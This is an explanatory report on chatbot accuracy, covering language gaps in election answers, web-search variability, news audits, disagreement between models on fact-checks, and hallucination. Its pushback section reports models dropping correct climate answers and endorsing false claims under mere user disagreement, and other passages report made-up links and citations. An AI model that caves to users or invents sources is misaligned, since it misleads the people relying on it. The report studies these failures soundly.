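De la Fuente attributes the gap partly to a shortage of Spanish sources, according to ISD. That probably explains some of it, but the models cited much the same mix of sources in both languages. Another reason may be that the models sometimes didn't search. When they cited nothing in response to the ordinary questions, their answers were complete only a third of the time, and less than a tenth of the time in Spanish. On the leading questions, about one in six Spanish answers had no links, compared with about 3% of English answers.

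On those leading questions, the language gap was small. The chatbots rejected the misleading claim in 91% of English answers and 89% of Spanish ones, and affirmed it in 4 of 300 English answers and 7 of 300 Spanish ones. Journalists and fact-checkers have covered the best-known false claims about US elections extensively, so the models had plenty of material to draw on. They did worse on claims that were vaguer or less thoroughly debunked. Five of the six chatbots failed to refute a claim about ballot harvesting (the collection of other people's ballots) in North Carolina in at least one language.

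ISD asked each question only once per model and language, so a difference on any single question could be chance, but chance can't plausibly explain a 16-point gap over 900 answers in each language. The overall level of accuracy is less certain, because the researchers chose states with recent rule changes and legal disputes, where models were most likely to go wrong, and tested five of the six models through an API instead of the public website.

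Spanish isn't always this far behind. Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that models in a climate study by UNESCO and University College London averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and about the same in Spanish, French and Portuguese. They scored 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. Basic climate science is available in Spanish worldwide, unlike Minnesota's absentee ballot rules. ISD also marked answers down for omissions, which a simple right-or-wrong test wouldn't do.

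In a test before the 2024 election, more than half of chatbots' Spanish answers about the election already contained incorrect information, compared with 43% of the English ones, according to Fortune (2024). Proof News' *AI Models Falter Answering Election Questions in Spanish* gives an example from Gemini, which began its English answer on voter fraud by calling it "incredibly rare" but began its Spanish answer with a list of ways to root it out. Errors seem to have become much less common since then, though the newer study used different questions and marking. It still found more errors in Spanish than in English.

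### Pushback

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with the user, including by dropping a correct answer when challenged. Much of it probably comes from the way developers tune chatbots. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, r, so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

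The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that get high scores. If raters sometimes prefer an answer because it agrees with them, the reward model learns to give agreement a higher score.

Training can turn raters' slight preference into a chatbot's strong habit. Suppose that in 60% of comparisons, raters prefer an answer that gives way to a mistaken user over one that holds firm. The reward model will score giving way about 0.41 higher. Developers usually limit how far the chatbot can drift from its earlier behaviour, with a setting called β. In the standard version of this method, the best trade-off between reward and drift multiplies the odds of giving way by exp(0.41/β). If β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of about 58, so a chatbot that used to give way 10% of the time would now do so about 86% of the time. Real training also rewards accuracy and covers many other situations,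 so the actual effect may be far smaller.

A user's objection becomes part of the model's input. In ordinary writing, people who are told they are wrong often apologise and correct themselves, and a model trained on that text may respond the same way. Leona Verdadero, UNESCO's lead author on the climate study, called the problem a design flaw and said that models "are incentivised to agree with their user" (Kitson, 2026, *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged*).

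The study *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* came out at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. The researchers disputed correct answers from 15 models, first by simply disagreeing, then by claiming expertise, and finally by presenting made-up evidence. Every model backed down on some questions, and some even endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

Das (2026), in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back*, found that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure, from about 90% on neutral questions. The models therefore lost somewhat more than a third of their correct answers. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement.

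Global Issues makes clear that, of the answers that changed, eight in ten did so after the first objection. Kitson's article instead says that eight out of ten systems changed their responses after mild disagreement or a plausible false claim. Combined with the fall in accuracy, the Global Issues figure means that the first objection overturned very roughly a quarter of all answers.

A chatbot should change its answer when a user gives it better evidence, but an objection with no reason is weak evidence. If a model is right on 90% of questions, the odds are nine to one that its answer is right. An objection alone should change the answer only if users are more than nine times as likely to object to a wrong answer as to a right one. This seems very unlikely for climate change, where many people who object will do so because they hold the false belief.

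Most of the concessions came before the researchers had offered any evidence. Some of the later ones are easier to excuse, because a convincing description of a new study should lower a model's confidence if it can't check whether the study exists, though the best reply would be to ask for the source.

Giving a model good evidence doesn't solve the problem either. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2026) gave 19 models climate claims with evidence, and varied both the evidence and the kind of pressure from the user. Given the same evidence, models made errors under pressure that they didn't make when the user was neutral.

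The election study's results were more encouraging because chatbots rarely accepted the false claims in its leading questions. But its testers sent only one message per conversation. De la Fuente and colleagues call their findings a best case and warn that answers could get worse in a longer conversation. The two studies covered different subjects, so they are only loosely comparable, but a model that rejects a false claim at first may still accept it when the user insists.

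Objecting to an answer is therefore a poor way to test it. Suppose a user asks one of these models 100 climate questions and replies to every answer with "I don't think that's right". About 90 of the answers would be correct, and on the study's figures the model would immediately withdraw roughly 25 of them. Even if it also withdrew all ten wrong answers, about 70% of the withdrawn answers would have been right.

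## How web search and the date change the answer

Web search lets a chatbot find facts newer than its training data, but it is another reason answers differ, because two runs may retrieve different pages. The right answer may also have changed since some of those pages were published.

### From the question to the cited answer

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study coordinated by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, asked four chatbots "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" The official count kept rising, so the figure in an accurate first-day report was soon far too low. Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of the answers.

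A chatbot first decides whether to search the web. If it doesn't, it answers from its training data, which may be months out of date. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, put 651 questions about home internet services to small models from three companies every day for 90 days. ChatGPT cited nothing in 31% of its answers. The researchers later repeated the questions with the searches visible, and the results suggest that ChatGPT hadn't searched for most of the answers without citations.

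If the chatbot does search, it writes its own queries. ChatGPT turned each question into about four queries, which kept only 43% of the question's words. It added the current year to 23% of its queries and a brand that the user hadn't named to 28%. Of all the different queries it wrote in two runs on the same day, only 2.7% appeared in both. For the earthquake question, one run might search for "Myanmar earthquake latest death toll" and another for "Myanmar earthquake casualties", which matches an early report just as well as a recent one.

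The search software then returns a ranked list of pages. ChatGPT consulted 26 pages per question on average, and 97% of them were missing from Google's top 50 results for the same queries. Some publishers also affect the list by blocking AI companies from collecting their pages, and the BBC actively restricts such collection. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the Stanford test of same-day BBC news, found that three of the six chatbots almost never cited the BBC, although every question came from a BBC article.

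The search results may contain nothing useful, or a page on the right topic with a different figure. Stanford HAI describes a question about India's share of the world's merchant mariners. A BBC Hindi article gave 7%, but the model found an English-language industry site that gave 10 to 12%, and answered 10%. The model reported its source faithfully, but a user would have had no way of knowing that another source disagreed.

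The chatbot uses only a few of the pages it finds. ChatGPT cited about three of the 26 pages it found. It cited 44% of the pages ranked first but only 3.5% of those ranked 11th to 20th. The order itself accounted for part of this difference. When Chen and Koudas showed ChatGPT's model the same eight sources in different orders, it cited a given source 60% of the time if it came first and 43% if it came last. Order had no such effect on Gemini's model. A small change in the ranking can therefore change which source ChatGPT relies on. A page can also match a query very well and still be old.

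The answer also depends on which passage the chatbot uses, since one article may give separate counts for the dead, the injured and the missing. Suzgun and colleagues describe models that found the right topic but the wrong total, such as crude oil imports instead of all imports.

Finally, the model writes the answer, which is usually right if the model has the right page in its input. Misreading a correct source accounted for only 3.3% of the errors in the Stanford test. But the model can still add things from memory. In 46% of the cases where ChatGPT named a brand that wasn't in the question, none of the pages it cited mentioned that brand.

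Citations can also be wrong when the rest of the answer is right. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* describes a March 2025 test by the Tow Center for Digital Journalism. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave an excerpt from each article to eight AI search tools, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. The task was fairly easy because they chose excerpts that led to the original article within Google's first three results, but the tools tended to guess when they couldn't find the article. Some made up links, as chatbots have made up references in health answers, and some cited copies of the article on other websites. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Citations could be wrong even when the publisher had a licensing deal with the AI company.

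Those tools are now several generations old, but how often a chatbot cites sources is still a poor guide to whether its answers are right. In the 2026 Stanford test, GPT-5 cited a source in 98% of its answers but ranked fifth out of six for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 85% of its answers, and ranked third.

### How much of the change comes from the date

Any of these steps can turn out differently from one day to the next, or even within five minutes. To distinguish day-to-day changes from chance variation, researchers have to ask the same question several times on the same day. *Don't Measure Once* (2026) did this with ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Mode. The average overlap in sources between two runs within 24 hours was between 32 and 43%, much the same as between runs on different days, so most of the day-to-day change in sources was due to chance.

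The date matters more over several weeks. Chen and Koudas compared how often each chatbot cited the same pages in different fortnights. For ChatGPT, consecutive fortnights shared 40% of the variation in how often pages were cited, but fortnights ten weeks apart shared only 14%. Gemini's citations were somewhat more stable, and fortnights ten weeks apart shared 29% of the variation.

Small changes to the question add to the inconsistency. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that the sources in Google's AI Overviews were 29% less similar after cosmetic edits to a query than after repeating the same query. Ordinary Google results were more consistent.

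Answers don't always change when their sources do. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* (2025) repeated its searches about two months apart and found that the answers covered largely the same topics, even though the sources had shifted. This is somewhat reassuring, but two answers can cover the same topics and still differ on facts such as a death toll.

Whether search makes a chatbot more or less consistent seems to depend on what the model already knows. Chen and Koudas had models rank products repeatedly and scored how closely the rankings from identical requests agreed, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Search made Gemini's model slightly less consistent, lowering its score from 0.82 from memory to 0.76. For little-known software companies, search raised the score of ChatGPT's model from 0.36 from memory to 0.59. Both models were most consistent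 when the researchers gave them a fixed set of facts, which suggests that much of the remaining variation comes from the search itself.

### Before and after a fact check

Full Fact's trial tested what happens to chatbots' answers when an accurate new page appears on the web. From February 2026, its reporters wrote a neutral question about each claim they were checking and put it to Grok, ChatGPT and three Gemini models just before publishing their article. They asked again once the article was online.

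In the first five months, Full Fact identified 39 major errors, 33 before a fact check was published and 6 after. It counted an item once even if several models got it wrong, so the 39 errors cover 67 wrong answers. Of the 33 errors made before a fact check, 27 concerned pictures or videos. For example, ChatGPT mistook a scene from an Egyptian television series for real footage of an Israeli soldier. Questions about pictures and videos are especially hard before a fact check exists, because a search may find little except posts that repeat the claim.

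Many answers improved after publication. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window or a Green Party campaign video later answered correctly. Five of the six errors after publication repeated earlier ones. Grok still called a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant real, and Gemini 3.1 Pro still called real footage of a 2020 market fire AI-generated. The sixth error was a new mistake by Grok about Mamdani's job.

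Some of the corrected answers cited Full Fact's articles, which is good evidence that the articles helped, but the trial probably overstates their effect. If a chatbot calls each fake picture real on half of all runs, and testers ask again only about the pictures it got wrong the first time, about half of the new answers will be right even if nothing on the web has changed. Asking the same question several times before and after each article is published would show how much of the improvement was chance.

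Google and OpenAI objected to the use of a developer channel, and Google also called the Gemini models out of date. X didn't respond.

The age of the models explains very few of the errors. Two of the three Gemini models belonged to an older generation, but 35 of the 39 errors remain without their answers. Without any Gemini answers, 30 remain, 26 of them from Grok.

Google ran its own retest only after Full Fact got in touch, when the fact checks were already online. Gemini's website answered correctly with those articles available, but the retest doesn't show how it would have answered on the day the rumour spread.

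OpenAI's other objection, that the questions contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves, is stronger. All nine of ChatGPT's errors on the list concerned pictures or videos. If ChatGPT couldn't open them, its answers are weak evidence of how well it judges an image that a user uploads. But then it should have said that it couldn't see the picture instead of naming a car boot sale.

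The trial's most serious limitation is that Full Fact tested every model, including Grok, through the developer channel. It did so because it couldn't tell which versions the public websites were running, but those websites can use different models, instructions and search settings. Full Fact also listed the errors without the total number of questions, and it asked only about claims its reporters had already chosen to check. The trial is good evidence that these models made confident mistakes about current rumours, but it can't show how often ordinary users see them.

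### The same 22 questions every day

Full Fact's benchmark, published in October 2026, uses more ordinary questions, ranging from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers. Its staff put the 22 questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and marked the repeated answers by hand. TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on what appears to be the same test, lists the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

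The staff used five criteria:

- Factuality: whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence correctly.
- Transparency: whether the answer cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
- Timeliness: whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognises that its knowledge may be old.
- Consistency: whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across wordings.
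- Civic responsibility: whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

The chatbots in *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* did better than the title suggests. They answered many of the questions reliably and accurately, and none repeated the central false claim behind the more sensitive ones. Huo (2026) describes a similar result in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, which covers a test by the US broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites. Chatbots mostly debunked false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, but the AI summaries above search results did worse.

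Most of the timeliness failures involved policies or figures that had changed. This is predictable, because a benefit rate that applied for a whole year appears on many web pages, while its replacement appears at first on only a few. A model that doesn't search, or finds one of the older pages, will probably give the old rate, and that error can cost someone money.

Full Fact found clear failures of consistency in only "a handful of cases", including one model that stopped giving a coherent answer. Such failures can occur even if a chatbot performs fairly well on any one day. Suppose a chatbot answers a question correctly on 95% of runs. If asked once a day for 70 days, it would be wrong three or four times on average, and the chance of at least one wrong answer would be 97% (1 − 0.95⁷⁰). Daily testing is therefore very likely to expose occasional errors, even though someone who asked this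 chatbot only once would have a 5% chance of getting a wrong answer.

Asking a chatbot the same question once a day can't show why its answer changed. An answer that is wrong on Sunday and right on Monday may have changed because of a new web page or an updated model, but it could just as easily be chance. If the chatbot were asked ten times each day and gave four wrong answers both days, the day probably made no difference.

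### What European broadcasters found in 2025

The EBU's study produced the most widely quoted error rate for chatbots and news. In late May and early June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, led by the BBC, put 30 core questions and some of their own to the free versions of four chatbots. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages. The study's percentages are based on the 2,709 answers to the core questions.

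| Chatbot | At least one significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |
| All four | 45% | 31% |

The EBU's press release *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) reported that assistants misrepresented the news in 45% of answers. That overstates the result, because the 45% covers answers with any significant issue, including a missing source or too little context. Major accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, which is closer to what most people would call misinformation and is still a very high rate for questions about the news.

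Some of those errors were outdated facts. DW, Germany's international broadcaster, found an answer that named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had taken over. Another named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after Mark Rutte had replaced him. In both cases, the model's training data probably contained far more text about the former office-holder, and either the model didn't search the web or the search didn't correct the error.

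Gemini accounts for much of the sourcing problem. The average for the other three chatbots is 18%. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini presented jokes from a satirical radio programme as fact. Its link for the programme went to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper, and the video contained none of the information in the answer. The broadcasters had asked the chatbots to use their own reporting where possible, which may have made sourcing harder than usual but doesn't excuse a link to the wrong organisation.

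Chatbots did much worse on questions about changing events than on questions about settled facts. Excluding sourcing problems, 48% of answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Yet the chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions, or 0.5%.

In an earlier round that the BBC ran on its own in December 2024, 45 of its journalists judged AI assistants' answers to 100 news questions and found significant issues in 51% of the answers, according to The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact-checking in BBC news study*. In the second round, the share was 37% among the answers the BBC judged. This is the fairest comparison available because the same organisation did the judging, but the questions and parts of the method had changed. A fall of 14 points in about six months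 is still substantial progress.

The companies have since replaced the models in both rounds, so the 45% describes the free chatbots of mid-2025 and doesn't measure the error rate of current ones.

### Same-day news in 2026

In the more recent Stanford audit, Suzgun and colleagues tested six chatbots with web search on. For two weeks in February 2026, they generated 150 multiple-choice questions a day from that day's BBC stories in six languages. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, at 95.6%, and four of the six chatbots scored above 90%. GPT-5 scored 85%, and GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, scored 69%.

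When the researchers switched off search, accuracy fell from between 89 and 97% to between 51 and 61%. Even with search on, most errors began with the search itself. Of 1,497 wrong answers, 38.8% came from a failure to find relevant material, and another 32.7% from a source on the same topic with different details. Not all of the answers marked wrong were false, because the test counted the BBC's figure as correct even if another source gave a different one.

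Outdated information and confused dates caused only 1.8% of the errors. This seems to conflict with Full Fact's results because the two tests used different kinds of questions. The Stanford questions stated the day's date and concerned events that were hours old, so a model that found nothing about an event usually had no older answer to give. A question about a benefit rate or a chancellor does have an older answer, which may be very familiar.

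There was also no sign that the chatbots were unusually inaccurate on particular days. GPT-5's daily accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, which is what chance alone would produce with 150 questions and 85% accuracy. But the questions changed every day, so this shows only that average accuracy was steady, not whether a chatbot would have given the same answer if asked the same question again.

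The high scores partly reflect the multiple-choice format, which is easier than an ordinary question because the right answer is on the screen. When the researchers removed the options from one day's questions in April, accuracy fell from 87% to about 71%. Accuracy also varied by language, averaging 79% in Hindi and between 89% and 91% in the other five languages. The chatbots read Hindi well enough, but their searches often returned English pages instead of local reporting. All the requests came from servers in the United States, which may have made this worse.

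Small mistakes in the question lowered scores far more. The researchers changed one detail in questions about US and Canadian news, imitating a user who had misremembered a name. The four leading models in this part of the test had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions. With the false detail, Grok 4 fell to 70% and GPT-5 to 19%. Chatbots handled the misleading claims in ISD's election study far better, but many of those claims had already been in the news, whereas no published fact check exists for a detail that one user got wrong.

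Flagging a false detail did not always lead to a correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro flagged 80% of the false details but gave the right final answer only 55% of the time. Grok 4 flagged 59%, but its searches often found the correct facts anyway.

A chatbot's rank depends heavily on how the test counts errors. Forum AI, a start-up, used its own AI judges to test news answers in *Introducing NewsBench* (2026). ChatGPT did best, with at least one factual error in about 9% of answers, and Grok did worst, with 43%. In the Stanford test, however, GPT-5 had come well behind Grok. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that the Forum AI study used more than 3,100 questions, and that nearly 36% of answers about elections contained a factual error.

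The models may have been different versions, but the results could also differ simply because the Stanford test marked one fact per question, while Forum AI looked for any error in a whole answer. If an answer makes 20 separate claims and each has a 98% chance of being right, independent of the others, the chance of at least one error is 33%. A chatbot that writes long, detailed answers can therefore do well on the first kind of test and badly on the second.

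## How far different chatbots disagree about the same claim

Two chatbots can get the same score on a test and still disagree about many of the answers. If each answers 70% of the questions correctly, they could disagree on anywhere from 0 to 60% of them, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. *Benchmark Illusion* (Yang and Wang, 2026) compared models' answers to MMLU-Pro, a set of about 12,000 multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Pairs of models that each scored above 60% gave different answers on 16–38% of the questions. The models answered with random sampling switched off, so chance explains little of this disagreement.

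Such differences can change the result of a study. When Yang and Wang had eight LLMs mark children's essays from a trial of a literacy programme, the programme's estimated effect ranged from 0.19 to 0.35, depending on the model. It had been 0.44 with human markers.

Disagreement on a test like MMLU-Pro has to shrink as scores rise, because two models that each score 90% can differ on at most 20% of the questions. But many claims people want to check are more obscure or less clear-cut than exam questions, and chatbots still often disagree about those.

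### Why products differ

Companies train their models on different texts, so one model's training data may include a fact that another's lacks. Their chatbots also search the web differently. For example, Suzgun and colleagues found that some chatbots almost never cite the BBC, so a new BBC report could correct an error in other chatbots' answers without affecting theirs.

Chatbots also have different rules about which questions they refuse to answer. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) describes a NewsGuard audit in which seven Chinese chatbots failed to debunk pro-China false claims 53% of the time, compared with 24% for ten Western ones. The main reason was that the Chinese chatbots often declined to answer questions on subjects Beijing considers sensitive, such as Taiwan. NewsGuard counts a refusal as a failure, so these figures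 don't mean the Chinese chatbots endorsed twice as many false claims.

Models can also agree on the facts but label a claim differently. Five models recently judged the claim "Slavery is illegal in every country in the world." Gemini rated it true, Claude and Grok mostly true, and models from OpenAI and Perplexity false. The right label depends on what "illegal" means, because although no country's law still allows one person to own another, many countries have no law that makes slavery a crime.

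### Five models and 997 claims

The slavery claim comes from *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, Yordanov and Jordanova, 2026), the most detailed study of such disagreements. The researchers gave five models 1,000 recent claims that users had submitted to Lenz, a fact-checking company. Each model could search the web and had to choose True, Mostly True, Mixed, Mostly False or False. Every model received the same wording of each claim and a brief definition of each verdict. The researchers dropped three claims that lacked a usable verdict, leaving 997.

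| Largest gap between any two of the five verdicts | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| None: all five agreed | 37% |
| One step, such as True and Mostly True | 40% |
| Two steps, such as True and Mixed | 12% |
| Three steps, such as True and Mostly False | 8% |
| Four steps: True and False | 3% |

On 63% of the claims, at least one model's verdict differed from the majority's, or there was no majority. In most of those cases, the verdicts were one step apart. They were two or more steps apart on 23% of claims and directly opposed on 3%. Some of the widest splits were about very obscure matters, such as whether a high-quality copy of a particular album exists, while others were about important news. When asked whether the US Senate had approved a resolution to halt hostilities against Iran, Claude and Gemini answered True, Grok answered False, and the other two models answered Mostly False.

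The 63% figure is for five models together, and someone who consults only two chatbots would see less disagreement. On average across the ten possible pairs, two models gave different verdicts on 36.5% of the claims. Direct contradictions, where one verdict is True and the other False, would be much rarer. Even when the five models split three to two between True and False, only six of the ten pairs contradict each other, so a random pair would have contradicted each other on at most 2% of claims.

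Much of the remaining disagreement reflects how readily each model uses the middle of the scale.

| Model | True | Mostly True | Mixed | Mostly False | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 51% | 20% | 7% | 10% | 13% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 41% | 26% | 5% | 14% | 14% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 60% | 7% | 4% | 5% | 23% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 32% | 28% | 12% | 16% | 11% |
| Grok 4.5 | 59% | 14% | 3% | 7% | 18% |

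Gemini and Sonar agreed least, on 49% of claims. Gemini answered True 28 percentage points more often than Sonar and False 12 points more often, so they must have disagreed on at least 40% of claims. Their totals are much closer when True is combined with Mostly True, and False with Mostly False. Gemini then put 67% of claims on the true side and 28% on the false side, compared with 60% and 27% for Sonar. The claims on each side may not have been the same, but the totals suggest that the models differed more in how they separated True from Mostly True, and False from Mostly False, than in how many claims they rated true or mostly true.

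### What an alpha of 0.77 means

Krippendorff's alpha is a standard measure of how far several judges agree beyond chance. It compares the disagreement between them with the disagreement that would remain if someone shuffled all their verdicts at random among the claims:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than randomly shuffling the verdicts would produce. The simplest version of alpha treats all differences alike. Pairs of models differed on 36.5% of claims on average, and two verdicts drawn at random from the whole study would differ about 68.7% of the time. Alpha would then be 1 − 0.365/0.687, or 0.47.

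Jordanov and colleagues used a version of alpha that gives wider gaps more weight, which suits a scale from True to False. In their data, a disagreement between True and False counts about four times as much as one between True and Mostly True. Because most of the gaps were small, alpha is much higher in this version, at 0.77. Klaus Krippendorff, after whom the measure is named, advised researchers to rely on judges' verdicts if alpha is at least 0.80, and to draw only tentative conclusions if it is between 0.667 and 0.80.

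By that standard, the five models are not quite interchangeable. They respond to much the same evidence, but a user can't assume that another model would give the same verdict. Like other measures of consistency, alpha doesn't measure accuracy.

### Confidence

The models rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. Gemini gave a 10 on 69% of claims and Claude on only 18%, so the same rating doesn't mean the same thing from both. A user who sees one chatbot's high rating learns little about whether the others would agree.

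The lowest of the five ratings was much more informative. The verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims when every model gave a 9 or 10, but on 54% when at least one model gave a 6 or lower. Much of that information came from Claude, which gave 121 of the 166 ratings of 6 or lower.

### Limits of the study, and what changed after May

Jordanov and colleagues did not establish the correct verdict for any claim. They argue that only one of the five labels can be right, or nearest to right, so every disagreement means at least one model was wrong. This is technically defensible, but it counts a verdict of "mostly true" as wrong whenever "true" is slightly better. The opposed verdicts are much stronger evidence of real errors.

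Professional fact-checkers also disagree with one another. *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) cites a study of 188 social media posts in which the older Grok 3 matched a fact-checker's verdict 57.9% of the time, while the fact-checkers matched one another 59.3% of the time. Some of the disagreement between chatbots therefore probably comes from the difficulty of the task.

The models also had no option to abstain. Jordanov and colleagues reasoned that a refusal gives the user no result, and that the confidence rating could capture any uncertainty. But "I can't tell" is the best answer to a claim that nobody can verify, and forcing a verdict makes missing evidence look like disagreement. Claude Fable 5 still returned no usable verdict on 145 of the original 1,000 claims, so the researchers reran those on an older Claude model. They ran each claim only once per model, so some of the disagreement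 may be ordinary variation between runs.

Lenz has a commercial interest in the result, because a fact-checking company benefits if people think one chatbot isn't enough. But it published the claims, verdicts and code, so others can check the counts. The claims came from its own users and may not be typical of what people ask chatbots.

The first version of the study, *Beyond Benchmarks* (Jordanov, 2026), reported in May that at least one model dissented, or no majority formed, on 67% of claims. It drew a lot of criticism on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, where Jordanov, as kostaj (2026), had posted it under the title *Disagreement among frontier LLMs on real-world fact-checks*. The prompt asked models to label each claim True, Mostly True, Misleading or False, but didn't define the labels or allow any explanation. Readers pointed out that a misleading statement can also be true. Three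 of the five models couldn't search the web. The programmer Simon Willison picked out a claim about a drone attack on Moscow ten days earlier, which a model without search had no way to check. Jordanov replied that an early version had included an "Abstain" option, but some models had used it heavily, apparently to avoid hard questions.

For the August version, Jordanov and colleagues defined the labels, replaced Misleading with Mixed and Mostly False, asked for reasoning before the verdict, and gave every model web search. They also used newer models and new claims. They didn't add an "I don't know" option, and they didn't repeat any runs, although Jordanov had told readers that the next version would include data on this.

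The share of claims with directly opposed verdicts fell from 21% in May to 3% in August. Jordanov and colleagues warn against comparing the two versions because the scale changed, and some models that answered False in May might have chosen Mostly False in August. But even if every gap of three or more steps counts as opposed, the August figure is only 11%. Web search probably explains part of the fall. The critics seem to have been right that much of the sharpest disagreement in May came from the test's design.

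### Claims known to be false

Tests with known false claims can show which chatbots are wrong as well as whether they disagree. In its regular audits, NewsGuard puts false claims from the news to leading chatbots. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* explains that NewsGuard uses three prompts for each claim: a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a request from someone trying to get around the chatbot's safeguards. The results include deliberate misuse, so they aren't the error rate an ordinary user would see.

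In August 2025, Claude repeated a false claim in 10% of its answers, Gemini in 17%, ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot each in 40%, Perplexity in 47% and Inflection's Pi in 57%, according to Euronews (2025). These percentages fit a test of 30 answers per chatbot, with ten claims each worded three ways. If so, Claude and Gemini differed by only two answers, which could be chance, but the gap between Claude and Pi is too large for that. The companies have since replaced most of these models.

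NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reported that chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35% of prompts on average, up from 18% a year earlier. Over the same period, the share of prompts they declined to answer fell from 31% to zero, so the share of prompts for which they correctly rejected the false claim also rose, from 51% to 65%. In its press release, NewsGuard (2025) acknowledged that its broader failure rate, which includes refusals, had fallen from 49% to 35%. Among the prompts that chatbots did answer, the share that produced false claims rose from about 26% to 35%, which is a real deterioration but much smaller than a doubling.

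Even this trend is uncertain, because the results vary so much with the claims NewsGuard chooses each month. NewsGuard's *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025) put the failure rate at 25%, down from 40% in June. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28% of the time in January 2026.

Another weakness of NewsGuard's test is that it contains only false claims, so a chatbot could get a perfect score by calling everything false, and the test can't detect errors about true claims. People also ask chatbots about true claims. Wack and Warren studied posts on X that users had asked Grok to verify in early 2026. Of the posts that Grok called either true or false, it judged 51.4% to be true. The researchers then had a Perplexity model check a sample. It agreed with 84% of Grok's true verdicts and 80% of its false ones, so the two models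 disagreed about as often on posts that Grok had accepted as on posts that it had rejected.

### Chatbots compared with ordinary search

Huo describes an NPR and NewsGuard test of how chatbots handle foreign propaganda. In July 2026, researchers asked six chatbots two questions about each of 15 false stories, one neutral and one that assumed the story was true. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. For example, all six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

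NPR counted an answer as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. Meta AI failed on a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France because it attributed the story to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. Its warning that it couldn't find official confirmation came only in the sixth paragraph.

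NPR argued that the fair comparison for the chatbots' failure rate of about a quarter is ordinary web search, which many people would otherwise use. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the false story uncritically. For this comparison, it counted a chatbot as failing only if the answer didn't challenge the story at all. The chatbots failed less often, even though this standard was generous to search, because a page with one good link passed even if a reader was more likely to click on a bad one.

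This is a good argument for starting to check a suspicious story with a chatbot, but a weaker one for stopping there. A page of search results can show that sources disagree, while a chatbot may give a single answer that hides the disagreement. The AI summaries above search results have the same problem. They failed to challenge the false stories more often than the ordinary links did, and Microsoft Bing's summaries failed to debunk them most of the time. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

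## Why chatbots invent facts and sources, and what has followed

The false stories in NewsGuard's tests were already online, but a chatbot can also produce a falsehood that nobody has published. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a paper in the journal *Nature*, reports that three chatbots all gave wrong answers when researchers asked them in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". Claude named an investment fund, the "Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund", which has no word beginning with B.

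### How a model fills a gap

An LLM can learn what kind of text comes next without learning the specific fact. A date follows "was born on", and a US legal citation has two parties, a volume number, the abbreviated name of a series of law reports, a page and a year. These patterns appear so often in the training text that a model can reproduce them perfectly. If the model never learned the right date, its probabilities for the possible next words still add up to 1, so sampling still picks something. It could produce "I don't know", but the training text has few examples of this because people rarely write about birthdays they don't know.

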